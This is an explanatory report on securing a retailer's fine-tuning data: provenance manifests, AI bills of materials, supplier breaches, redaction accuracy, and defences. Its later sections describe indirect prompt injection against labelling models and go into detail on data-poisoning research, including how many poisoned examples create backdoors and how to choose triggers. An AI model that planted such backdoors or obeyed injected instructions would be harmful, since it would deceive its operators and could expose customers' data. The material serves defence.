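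| Training software | Exact version of every package, with hashes |
| Test questions | Version 9, with the hash of the set |
| Approval | Signatures of the engineer who prepared the run and the manager who reviewed it |

Suppose someone changes a reply in the training store after approval so that it promises refunds for 90 days instead of 30. Before the run, the software recomputes the 20,000 hashes, joins them in order and hashes the result. This final hash no longer matches the value for source A, so the software stops. A missing or extra record would also change the final hash. Comparing the individual hashes with the log identifies the altered conversation. NSA, CISA and FBI say that if the database fails its certificate check at the start of a run, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database. The software must also train on the same copy it checked, or an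 intruder could change the data after the check.

Sampling weights set the share of training examples that come from each source. Of the November run's 25,000 draws, 20,000 come from the conversations and 5,000 from the 1,000 staff-written examples, so on average each conversation appears once and each staff-written example five times. If an insider swapped the two weights, each staff-written example would appear 20 times on average, and a false one would have four times its intended influence. Every record would still match its hash, so the coalition wants the weights recorded cryptographically. The signatures in this manifest cover them.

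The record includes processing versions because two versions of a redaction script can produce different text from the same conversation. The test questions also need a hash because, as NCSC-NZ points out, comparing a model's results with a reference set is worthless if an attacker has altered that set.

### Bills of materials in 2026

The manifest is an internal document. To exchange the kind of information it holds, organisations use a bill of materials, which lists components in a standard, machine-readable format. A software bill of materials covers code, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. NCSC-NZ tells organisations to require and maintain both, or equivalent documents, although elsewhere it describes AIBOMs as still emerging.

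The two leading formats for AI bills of materials are CycloneDX and an extended version of SPDX, an international standard for software. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) extended SPDX to cover datasets and the products of repeated training, as described in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. They checked the result against regulations such as the EU's AI Act and against six industrial uses, interviewed practitioners, and tried it in one company. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest test, which used CycloneDX, and describes tools that add stronger proof, such as AIBoMGen.

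| Format or tool | What it can record about data | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX with the AIBOM extension | Datasets and the products of each round of training | Depends on what the publisher discloses |
| CycloneDX | Datasets, licences, limitations and links to sources | Depends on what the publisher discloses |
| AIBoMGen | Datasets, hashes and the training environment, signed during training | Must run as part of the training itself |

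For the retailer, when the bill of materials is created matters more than whether it uses SPDX or CycloneDX. Software that writes the bill during training can hash the files it actually reads, whereas anyone compiling it afterwards has to rely on what people wrote down.

Erfan and colleagues found that an AIBOM built from a model's public documentation often lacks useful detail. They used an automatic tool to build one in CycloneDX format for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. All the required fields were complete, but these mostly identify the model. The fields that describe limitations, safety risks and responsible use were often weak or empty. Because the team generated the AIBOMs, the study doesn't show how many publishers provide one. The results suggest that a company that asks for an AIBOM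 in 2026 may receive a valid file with little in it about the training data. The retailer should name the fields it needs, starting with the datasets and their hashes.

### Suppliers, contracts and two breaches

Even a full bill of materials depends on the supplier's honesty and security, and a contract can set requirements for both. NCSC-NZ suggests terms that restrict the supplier's use of a customer's data for training, grant audit rights, require continuity of service, and state who is responsible for each part of security. Suppliers should also report incidents as soon as they discover them. The retailer also needs different conditions for different kinds of supplier.

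| Supplier | What it handles | Terms to add |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation firm | Conversations that its workers label or rate | Work inside the retailer's systems; a record of who made each label; no pasting into other AI tools |
| Data broker | Ready-made datasets | Origin and collection date of each part; evidence of the right to sell it; a hash for every record |
| Contractor | Help articles | A named account; a signature on each revision; a note of any text taken from elsewhere |
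| Company that hosts the model | Customers' messages, training files, adapters | Short retention; separation from other customers; a list of its own suppliers |

The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this, because a supplier that never looked for compromised data could sign truthfully. Ideally, the agencies would like suppliers to describe their filtering and provide test results, which would give the buyer evidence to evaluate.

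In March 2026, an intruder breached Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Attackers had added code to LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services, to steal passwords and access keys. The code was removed within hours, but Mercor had already installed it. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded experts' personal information.

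The extent of the loss is less certain. In a separate statement, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, but Nolan could not confirm the claim. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that at least seven lawsuits alleged that the breach exposed material such as recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

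Mercor says the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers have its experts work on the customers' own platforms. The company has an interest in saying so, but its reasoning is sound and supports the first term for annotation firms in the table. If the firm's workers label conversations inside the retailer's systems, an intruder at the firm can copy fewer conversations, as long as the stolen passwords don't also give access to those systems.

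Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, lost operational data to hackers in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. In the first, criminals took billing details and secrets, such as the keys that let one program use another. In the second, they broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, moved from there to its development machines, and gained access to datasets and other AI-related data. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers obtained transcripts of AI chats from fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces at Notion, a Fireworks customer that makes software for notes and documents, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular Notion customer.

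People who typed into Notion's assistant may not know of Fireworks, let alone the provider behind its research machines. The retailer should ask its own host to name such providers, and the retention limit in its contract should cover both development machines and those that serve customers.

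## Cleaning, redacting and labelling the data

A valid signature shows that the retailer's conversations haven't changed since intake, but they still contain names, repeated messages and wrong answers. Six processing stages turn them into a training file. Every stage reads or rewrites the text, so a fault in any of them can corrupt or expose the data even without an attacker.

| Stage | What it does | A common fault | How the fault shows | Check that catches it |
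|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Extracts text and fields from exported files | Swaps customers' messages and the assistant's replies | "Replies" that complain about late parcels | Parse files with known contents and compare |
| Removing duplicates | Deletes repeated conversations | Deletes different conversations that look alike | One topic shrinks sharply | Read a sample of the deleted pairs |
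| Redacting | Replaces personal details | Misses names, or removes useful numbers | Names in the output; placeholders where prices should be | Mark a sample by hand and count both errors |
| Selecting | Chooses 20,000 conversations | Favours easy questions | Topics appear in different proportions from the whole month | Compare the proportions |
| Labelling | Marks the topic and whether the reply was right | Treats an empty field as "right" | Nearly every reply has the same label | Have two people label the same sample |
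| Converting | Writes examples in the layout that training needs | Cuts long conversations off before the reply | Blank or half-finished replies | Turn finished examples back into text and compare |

### Parsing and removing duplicates

Later stages depend on accurate parsing. If the parser splits a phone number across two lines, for example, the redaction software may not recognise it. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in building a test set of 200 documents, mostly from PDF files. An ordinary extraction tool slightly mangled the text, while language models that read the pages as images lost some of the documents' structure.

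A mislabelled field can do more damage. Suppose an update makes the chat software save private staff notes in the reply field. The parser would treat the notes as answers to customers, and the model would learn to write them. A list of permitted fields wouldn't catch this, because the reply field is on the list, but a sudden change in the number or average length of replies would reveal it.

Software can find exact duplicates by comparing hashes. For near-duplicates, one method divides the number of words two messages share by the number of different words in both. "Where is my parcel 48213?" and "Where is my parcel 48977?" share four words out of six, a score of 0.67. "Can I return opened headphones?" and "Can I return unopened headphones?" also score 0.67, but may need opposite answers. No cut-off can separate these two pairs, but redaction does so by replacing each parcel number with a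 placeholder, which makes the parcel questions identical. The retailer should therefore remove exact duplicates before and after redaction, but only where both the question and the reply match.

### Redaction methods and their accuracy

Recall and precision measure how well redaction works. Recall is the share of real identifiers that the software finds, and low recall leaves customers exposed. Precision is the share of the software's redactions that are correct, and low precision means that it removes text the model needs.

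Pattern rules match text with a fixed shape, such as an email address. They are fast and easy to inspect, but names have no fixed shape. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested rules on 100 invented CVs that contained 900 personal details. The rules found 800 and missed the referee's name in every CV. They caught the applicant's name only because the software already had it and searched for it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) found that rules alone caught 57.4 per cent of identifiers in 100 real notes from a children's cancer service.

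Trained recognisers are usually small models that learn from labelled examples to mark names and places in context. They make more mistakes on text unlike those examples. Presidio, a free tool that Microsoft developed, combines a recogniser with pattern rules. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 1,000 real tutoring chats that a company had redacted with Presidio. Presidio had missed 159 names. The team's simulated examples suggest that missing capitals were a cause, as it caught "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia". About 65 per cent of the redacted messages contained a mistaken redaction, often because Presidio had redacted part of a sum as a driving licence or phone number. Numbers are also common in shop conversations. If the software redacted "30 days" as a date, a model fine-tuned on those conversations couldn't learn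 from them how long customers have to return goods.

Uppala (2026) tested the OpenAI Privacy Filter, which recognises identifiers, on customer-support text, the closest match to the retailer's data. When matches had to have exact boundaries to count, the filter found 84.1 per cent of the identifiers in English text, and 46.2 per cent of what it flagged was correct. It did well on emails and phone numbers but poorly on names and addresses.

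A large language model can use more context, and staff can tell it in words what to remove. In the test by Palacios and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0 per cent of identifiers. Of the 211 it missed in one run, 61 were local details such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building. Adding these categories to the instructions recovered 48 of the 61. For the retailer, similar details might be branch codes and staff initials.

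Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined all three methods on one workstation, so no text left the site. The software redacts anything that at least one detector finds. The table gives recall in per cent.

| Study | Text | Pattern rules | Trained recogniser, with or without rules | Language model | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palacios and colleagues | Hospital notes | 57.4 | 76–80 | 96.0 | Not tested |
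| Burkin | Nursing notes | 25.7 | 87.0 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Yashwant and colleagues | Invented CVs | 88.9 | 100 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tutoring chats | Not tested | 75–78 | 58–77 | Not tested |
| Uppala | Customer support | Not tested | 84.1 | Recall not reported | Not tested |

The rows aren't comparable because the studies counted different identifiers and scored partial matches differently. The perfect score comes from short, uniform CVs, and Yashwant and colleagues don't expect it on real text. On the tutoring chats, language models found no more identifiers than Presidio, but the best had 91 per cent precision with simple instructions, compared with 25 per cent for Presidio.

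The evidence supports using a language model as the main detector, with the other methods to catch what it misses. Combining them raises recall but lowers precision. In Burkin's final test on separate nursing notes, the combination missed only 10 of 889 identifiers, but its precision was 54 per cent, so nearly half of what it flagged was not an identifier. Asking the language model to check its own findings didn't solve this, because it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

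Burkin's software stops if any detector fails. Yashwant and colleagues instead suggest falling back on pattern rules if the recogniser won't load. A fallback suits a live assistant because a customer is waiting, but a monthly training run can wait until someone fixes the fault.

### What a recall figure leaves out

A high removal rate may cover only a few kinds of identifier. *Morpheus* (2026) discusses a report that a language model removed 99.2 per cent of identifying characters from German clinical letters. That figure included patients' names, birth dates, numbers and addresses, but not doctors' names, dates of care or institutions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors on scanned business documents and found that none covered seven of the eleven sensitive types it recorded. Even for US Social Security numbers, Presidio found 97 per cent of the documents that contained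 one, while Microsoft's Azure service found 70 per cent.

Recall also depends on the labels used to measure it. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, scored the same predictions against two sets of labels, and recall was up to 69 percentage points lower on one set than on the other. One set counted the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, while the other didn't because nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Human annotators can also miss identifiers. In the hospital study, language models redacted 414 identifiers that the annotators hadn't marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them confirmed every one.

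If the retailer's 20,000 conversations contain three identifiers each, 99 per cent recall still leaves 600 of the 60,000 in the data. At 96 per cent recall, 2,400 remain, and at 80 per cent, 12,000. If the misses at 99 per cent recall were independent, about 594 conversations (1 − 0.99³ = 2.97 per cent) would contain at least one missed identifier. In practice, the misses probably cluster in lower-case text and around uncommon names, which puts some customers at more risk than others.

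The retailer can easily catch many of these by searching each conversation for the name, email, phone number and address in the customer's account. This search won't catch the details of the neighbour who is collecting the parcel, so the retailer still needs the other detectors.

To measure its software's recall, the retailer needs people to mark every identifier in a random sample of conversations. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 3,000 identifiers. If the software missed 30 of them, its estimated recall would be 99 per cent, give or take about 0.4 percentage points, or more if misses cluster. A sample of 100 conversations would contain only about three misses, too few for a reliable estimate.

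Two people should mark each conversation, because one reader will overlook some details. In *RedactionBench*, 85 volunteers redacted 89.4 per cent of clearly sensitive items on average, but only 47.7 per cent of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Written rules would settle some of the context-dependent cases. Some identifiers will always remain, so the retailer should protect the redacted file as personal data. Differential privacy, which limits any one record's effect on training, can reduce the risk further.

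### Replacement data and restored identities

Redaction software can replace identifiers with placeholders or with realistic fakes, which is called synthetic replacement. Synthetic replacement doesn't increase recall, but it can hide the identifiers the software missed. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) calls this hiding in plain sight. If the retailer replaced 59,400 identifiers with believable fakes, the 600 real ones left would make up only 1 per cent of the identifiers in the file, and a reader couldn't easily pick them out. The retailer's own staff couldn't either, so they should look for misses before adding the fakes.

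Models trained on realistic fakes may leak more about the original personal details than models trained on meaningless placeholders. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) trained models on text that replaced personal details with either made-up words or realistic values. An attempt to infer the original details was 1.33 per cent accurate with the made-up words and 2.99 to 4.32 per cent accurate with the realistic values. This side experiment is weak evidence, but it supports using placeholders in training data and keeping realistic fakes for copies that outside reviewers read.

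Placeholders should be consistent within a conversation, so that the model can tell the customer from the neighbour. Yashwant and colleagues' software gives each distinct name a number, though it treats a person's full name and first name as two people. The retailer should restart the numbering for every conversation. Otherwise, someone could use a customer's placeholder to collect everything that customer has written.

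Writing whole conversations from scratch reduces exposure, but a generator can still produce text that looks sensitive. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) detected personal details in 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of its synthetic samples, although some of those details may not have belonged to real people.

None of these methods removes clues to a person's identity from the rest of the text. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a replacement tool, misses cases in which ordinary words together imply who someone is. Joining two tables makes people easier to identify. Palacios and colleagues cite hospital records from Washington State that contained no names or addresses. Researchers still matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to a single record each.

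The same could happen at the retailer by accident. An engineer adding product categories to the redacted conversations might join them to the order table by order number, and a careless query would bring back names and addresses too. Even without those columns, a record could identify a customer if only one person in a small town bought a particular pram on a particular day. After each join, software should reject unexpected columns and count how many records have a unique combination of town, product and date. The retailer can remove or generalise those details, for example by replacing the town with a region.

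### Selecting and labelling

The retailer could save computing time by selecting its 20,000 conversations before redaction, but that would expose all 200,000 unredacted conversations to the selection software and its operators. Burkin's model took 0.4 seconds per nursing note. At that speed, one workstation could redact all 200,000 conversations in about 22 hours, so redacting first is practical.

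A selection rule can distort good data. If the retailer keeps only short conversations, it will discard many difficult returns, leaving few examples to train the model to handle them. Comparing the selection with the whole month's data would reveal the gap. A quality filter also doesn't screen out poisoned data, because an attacker can write a false example that is clear and polite.

Labelling then records facts such as the topic and whether the reply was right. Vague definitions cause errors, for instance when one person marks a partial refund as "resolved" and another doesn't. To reduce these disagreements, Hsu and Berlin wrote detailed definitions for 12 kinds of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini apply them to 1.12 million examples from 77 datasets. While developing the definitions, they read samples of the model's output and revised the wording where it kept making mistakes.

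They also had two other models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, judge a sample of the cases where the new labels left out an identifier that the original labels included. The judges sided with the new labels 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining cases were ambiguous, but the result shows that automated labels still need checking even when the definitions are clear. The retailer could relabel the same 300 conversations whenever it changes the model or the labelling guide, and have people examine every label that changes.

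### Instructions hidden in the records

A language model that labels conversations is exposed to indirect prompt injection because it reads the customer's words in the same input as its own instructions. A customer could write a message that tells the model to mark a false reply as correct, and the retailer would train on that reply. A model that writes summaries might copy the customer's instruction into a summary, where the next model could read it. A message could also tell a redaction model to report no identifiers.

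*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found instructions aimed at AI systems on about 11,700 pages. Smaller models followed these instructions up to 8 per cent of the time when given plain text, and less often when the input kept the page's structure. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest, some emails made an assistant call its email-sending tool while summarising them. Neither study tested labelling models, so the success rate for such messages to the retailer could be higher or lower than 8 per cent.

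Removing the model's tools limits the harm most. A labelling model has no need to send messages, open files or search a database, and without those abilities a successful instruction can produce only a bad answer. *RedactionBench* found that leading models redacted better when asked to edit a file with a tool, but the researchers intercepted the edits and used them as a list of passages to redact. The retailer can do the same without giving the model access to real files.

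A fixed output format limits what the model can return. If the software accepts only "right", "wrong" or "unsure", the model can't pass on a hidden instruction, although it can still choose the wrong word. For redaction, Burkin's model returns a list of identifiers, and the software discards any that don't appear in the note. Palacios and colleagues had models return the whole note with placeholders for the identifiers, and one model cut its output so short that it found fewer identifiers than an older tool. Summaries need free text, so the retailer should treat them as no safer than the original messages. It should also send each conversation in a separate request, so one customer's text can't affect another's label.

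Having people check a random sample of labels catches widespread faults but can miss rare ones. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong label. If an attacker has changed only 20 labels out of 20,000, the chance of including one of them falls to 26 per cent. Reviewers should therefore also read conversations that mention labels, reviewers or AI instructions, and those where the label contradicts the customer's rating.

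### Converting to training format

The script that converts conversations into training data inserts special markers to show where a customer's message ends and the reply begins. If a customer types something that looks like a marker, a poorly written script could treat the rest of their message as the assistant's reply, which would let the customer write answers that the model is trained to give. The script should encode customers' text so that it can't become a marker, and check that each conversation has the same number of turns before and after conversion.

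The script also marks which tokens the model should learn to produce. At the retailer, these are the replies. If the script marks the customers' messages too, the model will learn to write them, along with any personal details that redaction missed. Sample answers may then sound like complaints. An engineer can catch this before training by printing a few finished examples with the marked tokens highlighted.

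### Attacks on the pipeline software

All six stages use some outside software. The Mercor breach began with password-stealing code in LiteLLM, an outside library. A labelling script might use the same kind of library, whose code would run where both the conversations and the access keys are readable.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning every package to an exact version and verifying its hash. This blocks later substitutions, but it doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious. The malicious code in LiteLLM was removed within hours, so waiting a week before installing new releases would have avoided it. Urgent security fixes need a faster route that still includes a review. Running the stages without internet access also makes it harder for malicious code to send anything out.

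The retailer also downloads recognisers and language models, which can carry malicious code. A file format that holds only weights keeps code out of the model file, but NCSC-NZ warns that attackers can also hide code in the installation scripts or preprocessing methods that come with a model. The retailer should inspect those files separately or avoid using them.

A compromised package could alter the training data instead of stealing it. To detect this, the retailer can write a small separate program that checks that each redacted conversation differs from the original only in the redacted passages. If a package changed "30 days" to "90 days" in a reply, the program would detect it. The program should share no packages with the redaction software, or one compromise could affect both.

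### Who can read the data during processing

Because the software in these stages needs unencrypted text, the retailer must limit who can open it and where copies go. OWASP notes that some engineers may need read-only access to training data. At the retailer, most engineers could write and test scripts on invented conversations, while only two or three people have access to the originals. Each script should read from one store and write to another so that it can't overwrite its input. A second person should approve any change to a script. OWASP also suggests monitoring for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours.

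Error messages and logs can expose conversations to people who have no access to the data store. If a script crashes and copies the faulty record into an error report, anyone who reads the report sees the customer's details. Burkin's detectors avoid this by returning only the position and type of each identifier. Burkin also had an AI coding assistant write the software without seeing any hospital notes. The assistant's test tool returned only counts and rates, and Burkin used fictional examples to describe errors to the assistant. The retailer can set the same rule for its engineers' coding assistants.

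Sending conversations to a hosted language model creates another copy outside the company. Palacios and colleagues used a hosted service under an agreement that it would neither keep the text nor train on it. The retailer should require the same terms or run the model itself. The retailer should also delete each stage's output once the next stage has passed its checks, since six stages can otherwise leave six copies of the same conversation.

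## Estimating how much poisoned data it takes to change a model

A false example that is clear and polite can pass every stage of cleaning, so the retailer needs to know roughly how many such examples could change its assistant. In several fine-tuning experiments, about 50 to 100 poisoned examples created a backdoor, even in a much larger training set. The effect of an attack that shifted a model's attitudes more broadly depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

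### How a few records create a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to promise a refund without a return whenever a customer mentions a certain obscure brand. The brand is the trigger. A toy model gives the false promise a score

z = u + vt,

where t is 1 if the message mentions the brand and 0 if it doesn't. The weight u covers what all the conversations have in common, and v covers the brand. The probability of the false promise is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A training step on one conversation changes v by

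Δv = η(y − p)t,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and y is 1 if the reply in that conversation contains the promise and 0 if it doesn't.

A clean conversation that never mentions the brand has t = 0, so it does not change v. Every poisoned conversation raises v. If z starts at −7, η is 0.1 and u stays fixed, the probability of the false promise is 0.1 per cent at first, about 5 per cent after 40 poisoned conversations, 50 per cent after 80 and 90 per cent after 180. Adding a million clean conversations that never mention the brand would not change these figures. An assistant that always gave the more probable reply would seem unaffected until about the 80th poisoned conversation and then change abruptly.

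Real language models use the same weights for many words, so training on clean data can weaken the link. The toy model still shows why researchers consider the number of poisoned examples a model has seen, as well as their share of the data. Researchers measure the effect of poisoning by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended.

### Experiments in which the count mattered

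The largest test was of pretraining, a model's initial training on a huge collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the team trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight. It also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data in each of these eight set-ups and trained every combination three times.

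Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted the attack as successful if it rose by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so the share fell about twentyfold without weakening the attack.

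The figure of 250 doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which the team tested separately. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger of three Latin words. For each poisoned example, the training data included a clean example of a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The remaining examples were harmless questions. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

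One of these models, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. It also answered 75 of 100 easy science questions correctly, compared with 50 for a model fine-tuned without poison and 95 for the original model. Someone testing only ability would therefore have rated the poisoned model above the other fine-tuned one.

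The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs,

s = (2/n)^(0.9^b),

where s is the attack success rate, n the size of the training set and b the number of poisoned examples. Setting s to 80 per cent gives b = 32 for 1,000 examples and b = 37 for 100,000. Both are below the counts the team measured, so the formula is a poor guide to the threshold, but it shows how little the threshold moves when the training set grows a hundredfold.

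The training settings had a larger effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. In sets of 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80 per cent rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. The same model also needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the harmful-request backdoor, possibly because OpenAI's service trains models differently. A count from one model and one task is therefore only a rough guide to the number needed for another.

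The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on how they are spread through training. The software usually processes examples in batches and adjusts the weights once per batch. In a test on a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments towards the attacker's behaviour, and dense packing produces fewer adjustments for the same number of examples.

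Ordinary shuffling would help an attacker targeting the retailer's system. The November run makes 25,000 draws, or about 781 batches of 32. If 100 of the conversations were poisoned, they would land in about 94 different batches, so nearly every one would contribute to a separate adjustment of the model.

### An attack in which the share mattered

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack on a model's general attitudes. A teacher model answered everyday questions under a hidden instruction to love a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and to keep its answers short. The team then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target, or in which a judging model detected any favour towards it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one that describes an API as "a software intermediary".

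Models fine-tuned on this text still picked up the preference. After training on answers written by Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80 per cent of replies to requests such as "Name your favourite ...". Models trained on clean data almost never named the targets. Defences applied to the dataset did little. The rate was still 64 per cent after a judging model with exact details of the attack had removed whatever it found suspicious, and 60 per cent after another model had reworded every answer. Rewording helped more against a dataset that favoured Stalin, cutting the rate from 33 to 8 per cent. The attack's effect also varied widely between models, with rates of 6, 74 and 96 per cent in three others trained on pro-Reagan data.

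To test whether the number of poisoned answers matters or their share of the training data, the team trained Gemma 3 on mixtures of clean answers and poisoned answers that favoured Catholicism. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40 per cent poisoned, so doubling the number of poisoned answers without changing their share did not make the attack more effective.

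The kind of question also mattered. The model named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended questions, but less than 20 per cent of the time after training on the same number of poisoned answers to moderately open ones. Support conversations are mostly about parcels and refunds, which leave little room to express an attitude. That should make this attack harder at the retailer, although the researchers didn't test customer support.

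### Why both results can be right

The likely explanation is that clean data opposes a broad shift but has little effect on a rare trigger. In the toy model, an attacker who wants the false promise in every conversation has to raise u, and every clean conversation lowers it. Training settles where these effects balance, when p equals the poisoned share. If 40 per cent of the conversations contain the promise, the model makes it 40 per cent of the time, whether there are 5,000 conversations or 10,000. Clean conversations don't lower the brand's weight v as long as they don't mention the brand.

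Draganov and colleagues also combined poisoned answers to open-ended questions with answers to narrow questions, such as sums. The attack was stronger when the narrow answers were poisoned too than when they were clean, which fits the explanation that clean answers counteract poisoned ones.

The evidence has gaps, however. The comparison of 40 per cent mixtures used one model and one target, and neither team tried both kinds of attack on the same data. Draganov and colleagues built a version with a trigger, in which mentions of Reagan made models favour Catholicism, but they poisoned 25,000 of its 50,000 examples. A much smaller number might have been enough, and testing this would provide direct evidence about the explanation.

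The explanation also predicts that common words are harder to turn into triggers. If the attacker chose "refund", thousands of clean conversations would contain the word, and their correct replies would push v back down. Clean data gives no such protection against an obscure brand or an odd phrase. But a trigger needn't look odd. For the two small models that learned to dismiss genuine security alerts, with 8 billion and 4 billion weights, the trigger was one user's identity. If an organisation's training data holds few genuine alerts about that person, it has few examples that would weaken the link.

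### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can sometimes make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered Michael in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Extra training didn't explain the difference, because training on the original 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still had no effect.

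The researchers explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears alongside the task of continuing a list of numbers, so training can't tell which of the two goes with German. It is easier for the model to attach the habit to the task, which is a larger feature of the text than one name, and the habit then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without German and leave the name as the only explanation. The formula for the share of the habit that appears in conversations with Michael is

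L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + qn_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they match except for the trigger. The constants a and c stand for the model's resistance to changing how it responds to the task and to the name.

With the team's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists give L = 3 per cent on their own and 76 per cent with 100,000 matching clean lists. With only 100 poisoned lists, L is 6 per cent even with the same 100,000 clean lists. There was a similar minimum in the experiments, where Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. The formula doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

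The effect also occurs with bird names. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got one of 208 American bird names that are no longer in use. The model then answered Michael in a nineteenth-century manner 8 per cent of the time. This rose to 72 per cent when the training data also included 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names. The similarity between the clean and poisoned data mattered. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German backdoor disappeared.

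The retailer's clean conversations have the same task and format as any poisoned ones, so they could supply this kind of contrast. But Clarke and colleagues also found that adding clean data weakened the attack again once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. In the retailer's case, 100 poisoned conversations would average 0.13 per batch, so the study gives no reason to expect clean data to strengthen the attack. However, the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor worked at far lower densities. The study's language-model experiments also used only two small models and data the team built for them.

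These studies weaken the suggestion from NSA, CISA and FBI that good examples should outnumber bad ones. Adding good examples may work against a broad shift, but it did little against the rare triggers that Souly and colleagues tested, and it can help to create a backdoor. To test a suspicious batch from a supplier, the retailer should therefore train a trial adapter on the whole mixture, because training on the batch alone could give a reassuring result that no longer holds once the batch is mixed with 20,000 ordinary conversations.

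### Poisoned logs of agents' actions

Companies also fine-tune agents on logs of what earlier agents saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on such logs using τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help a shop's simulated customers. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 4,000 logged examples, some of which they had poisoned so that the agent would send a customer's details to an outside server when a trigger appeared in a tool's output.

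The attack success rate was 0 per cent with 40 poisoned examples, 1 per cent with 80, and 97 per cent with 100. A developer who tested only 80 could have concluded that the system was safe. In a larger dataset of about 45,000 web-browsing steps, 225 poisoned steps were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1 per cent. The attack on the larger dataset needed more poisoned items, but they made up a smaller share of the data. Because the tasks also differ, the comparison can't show whether the number or the share matters.

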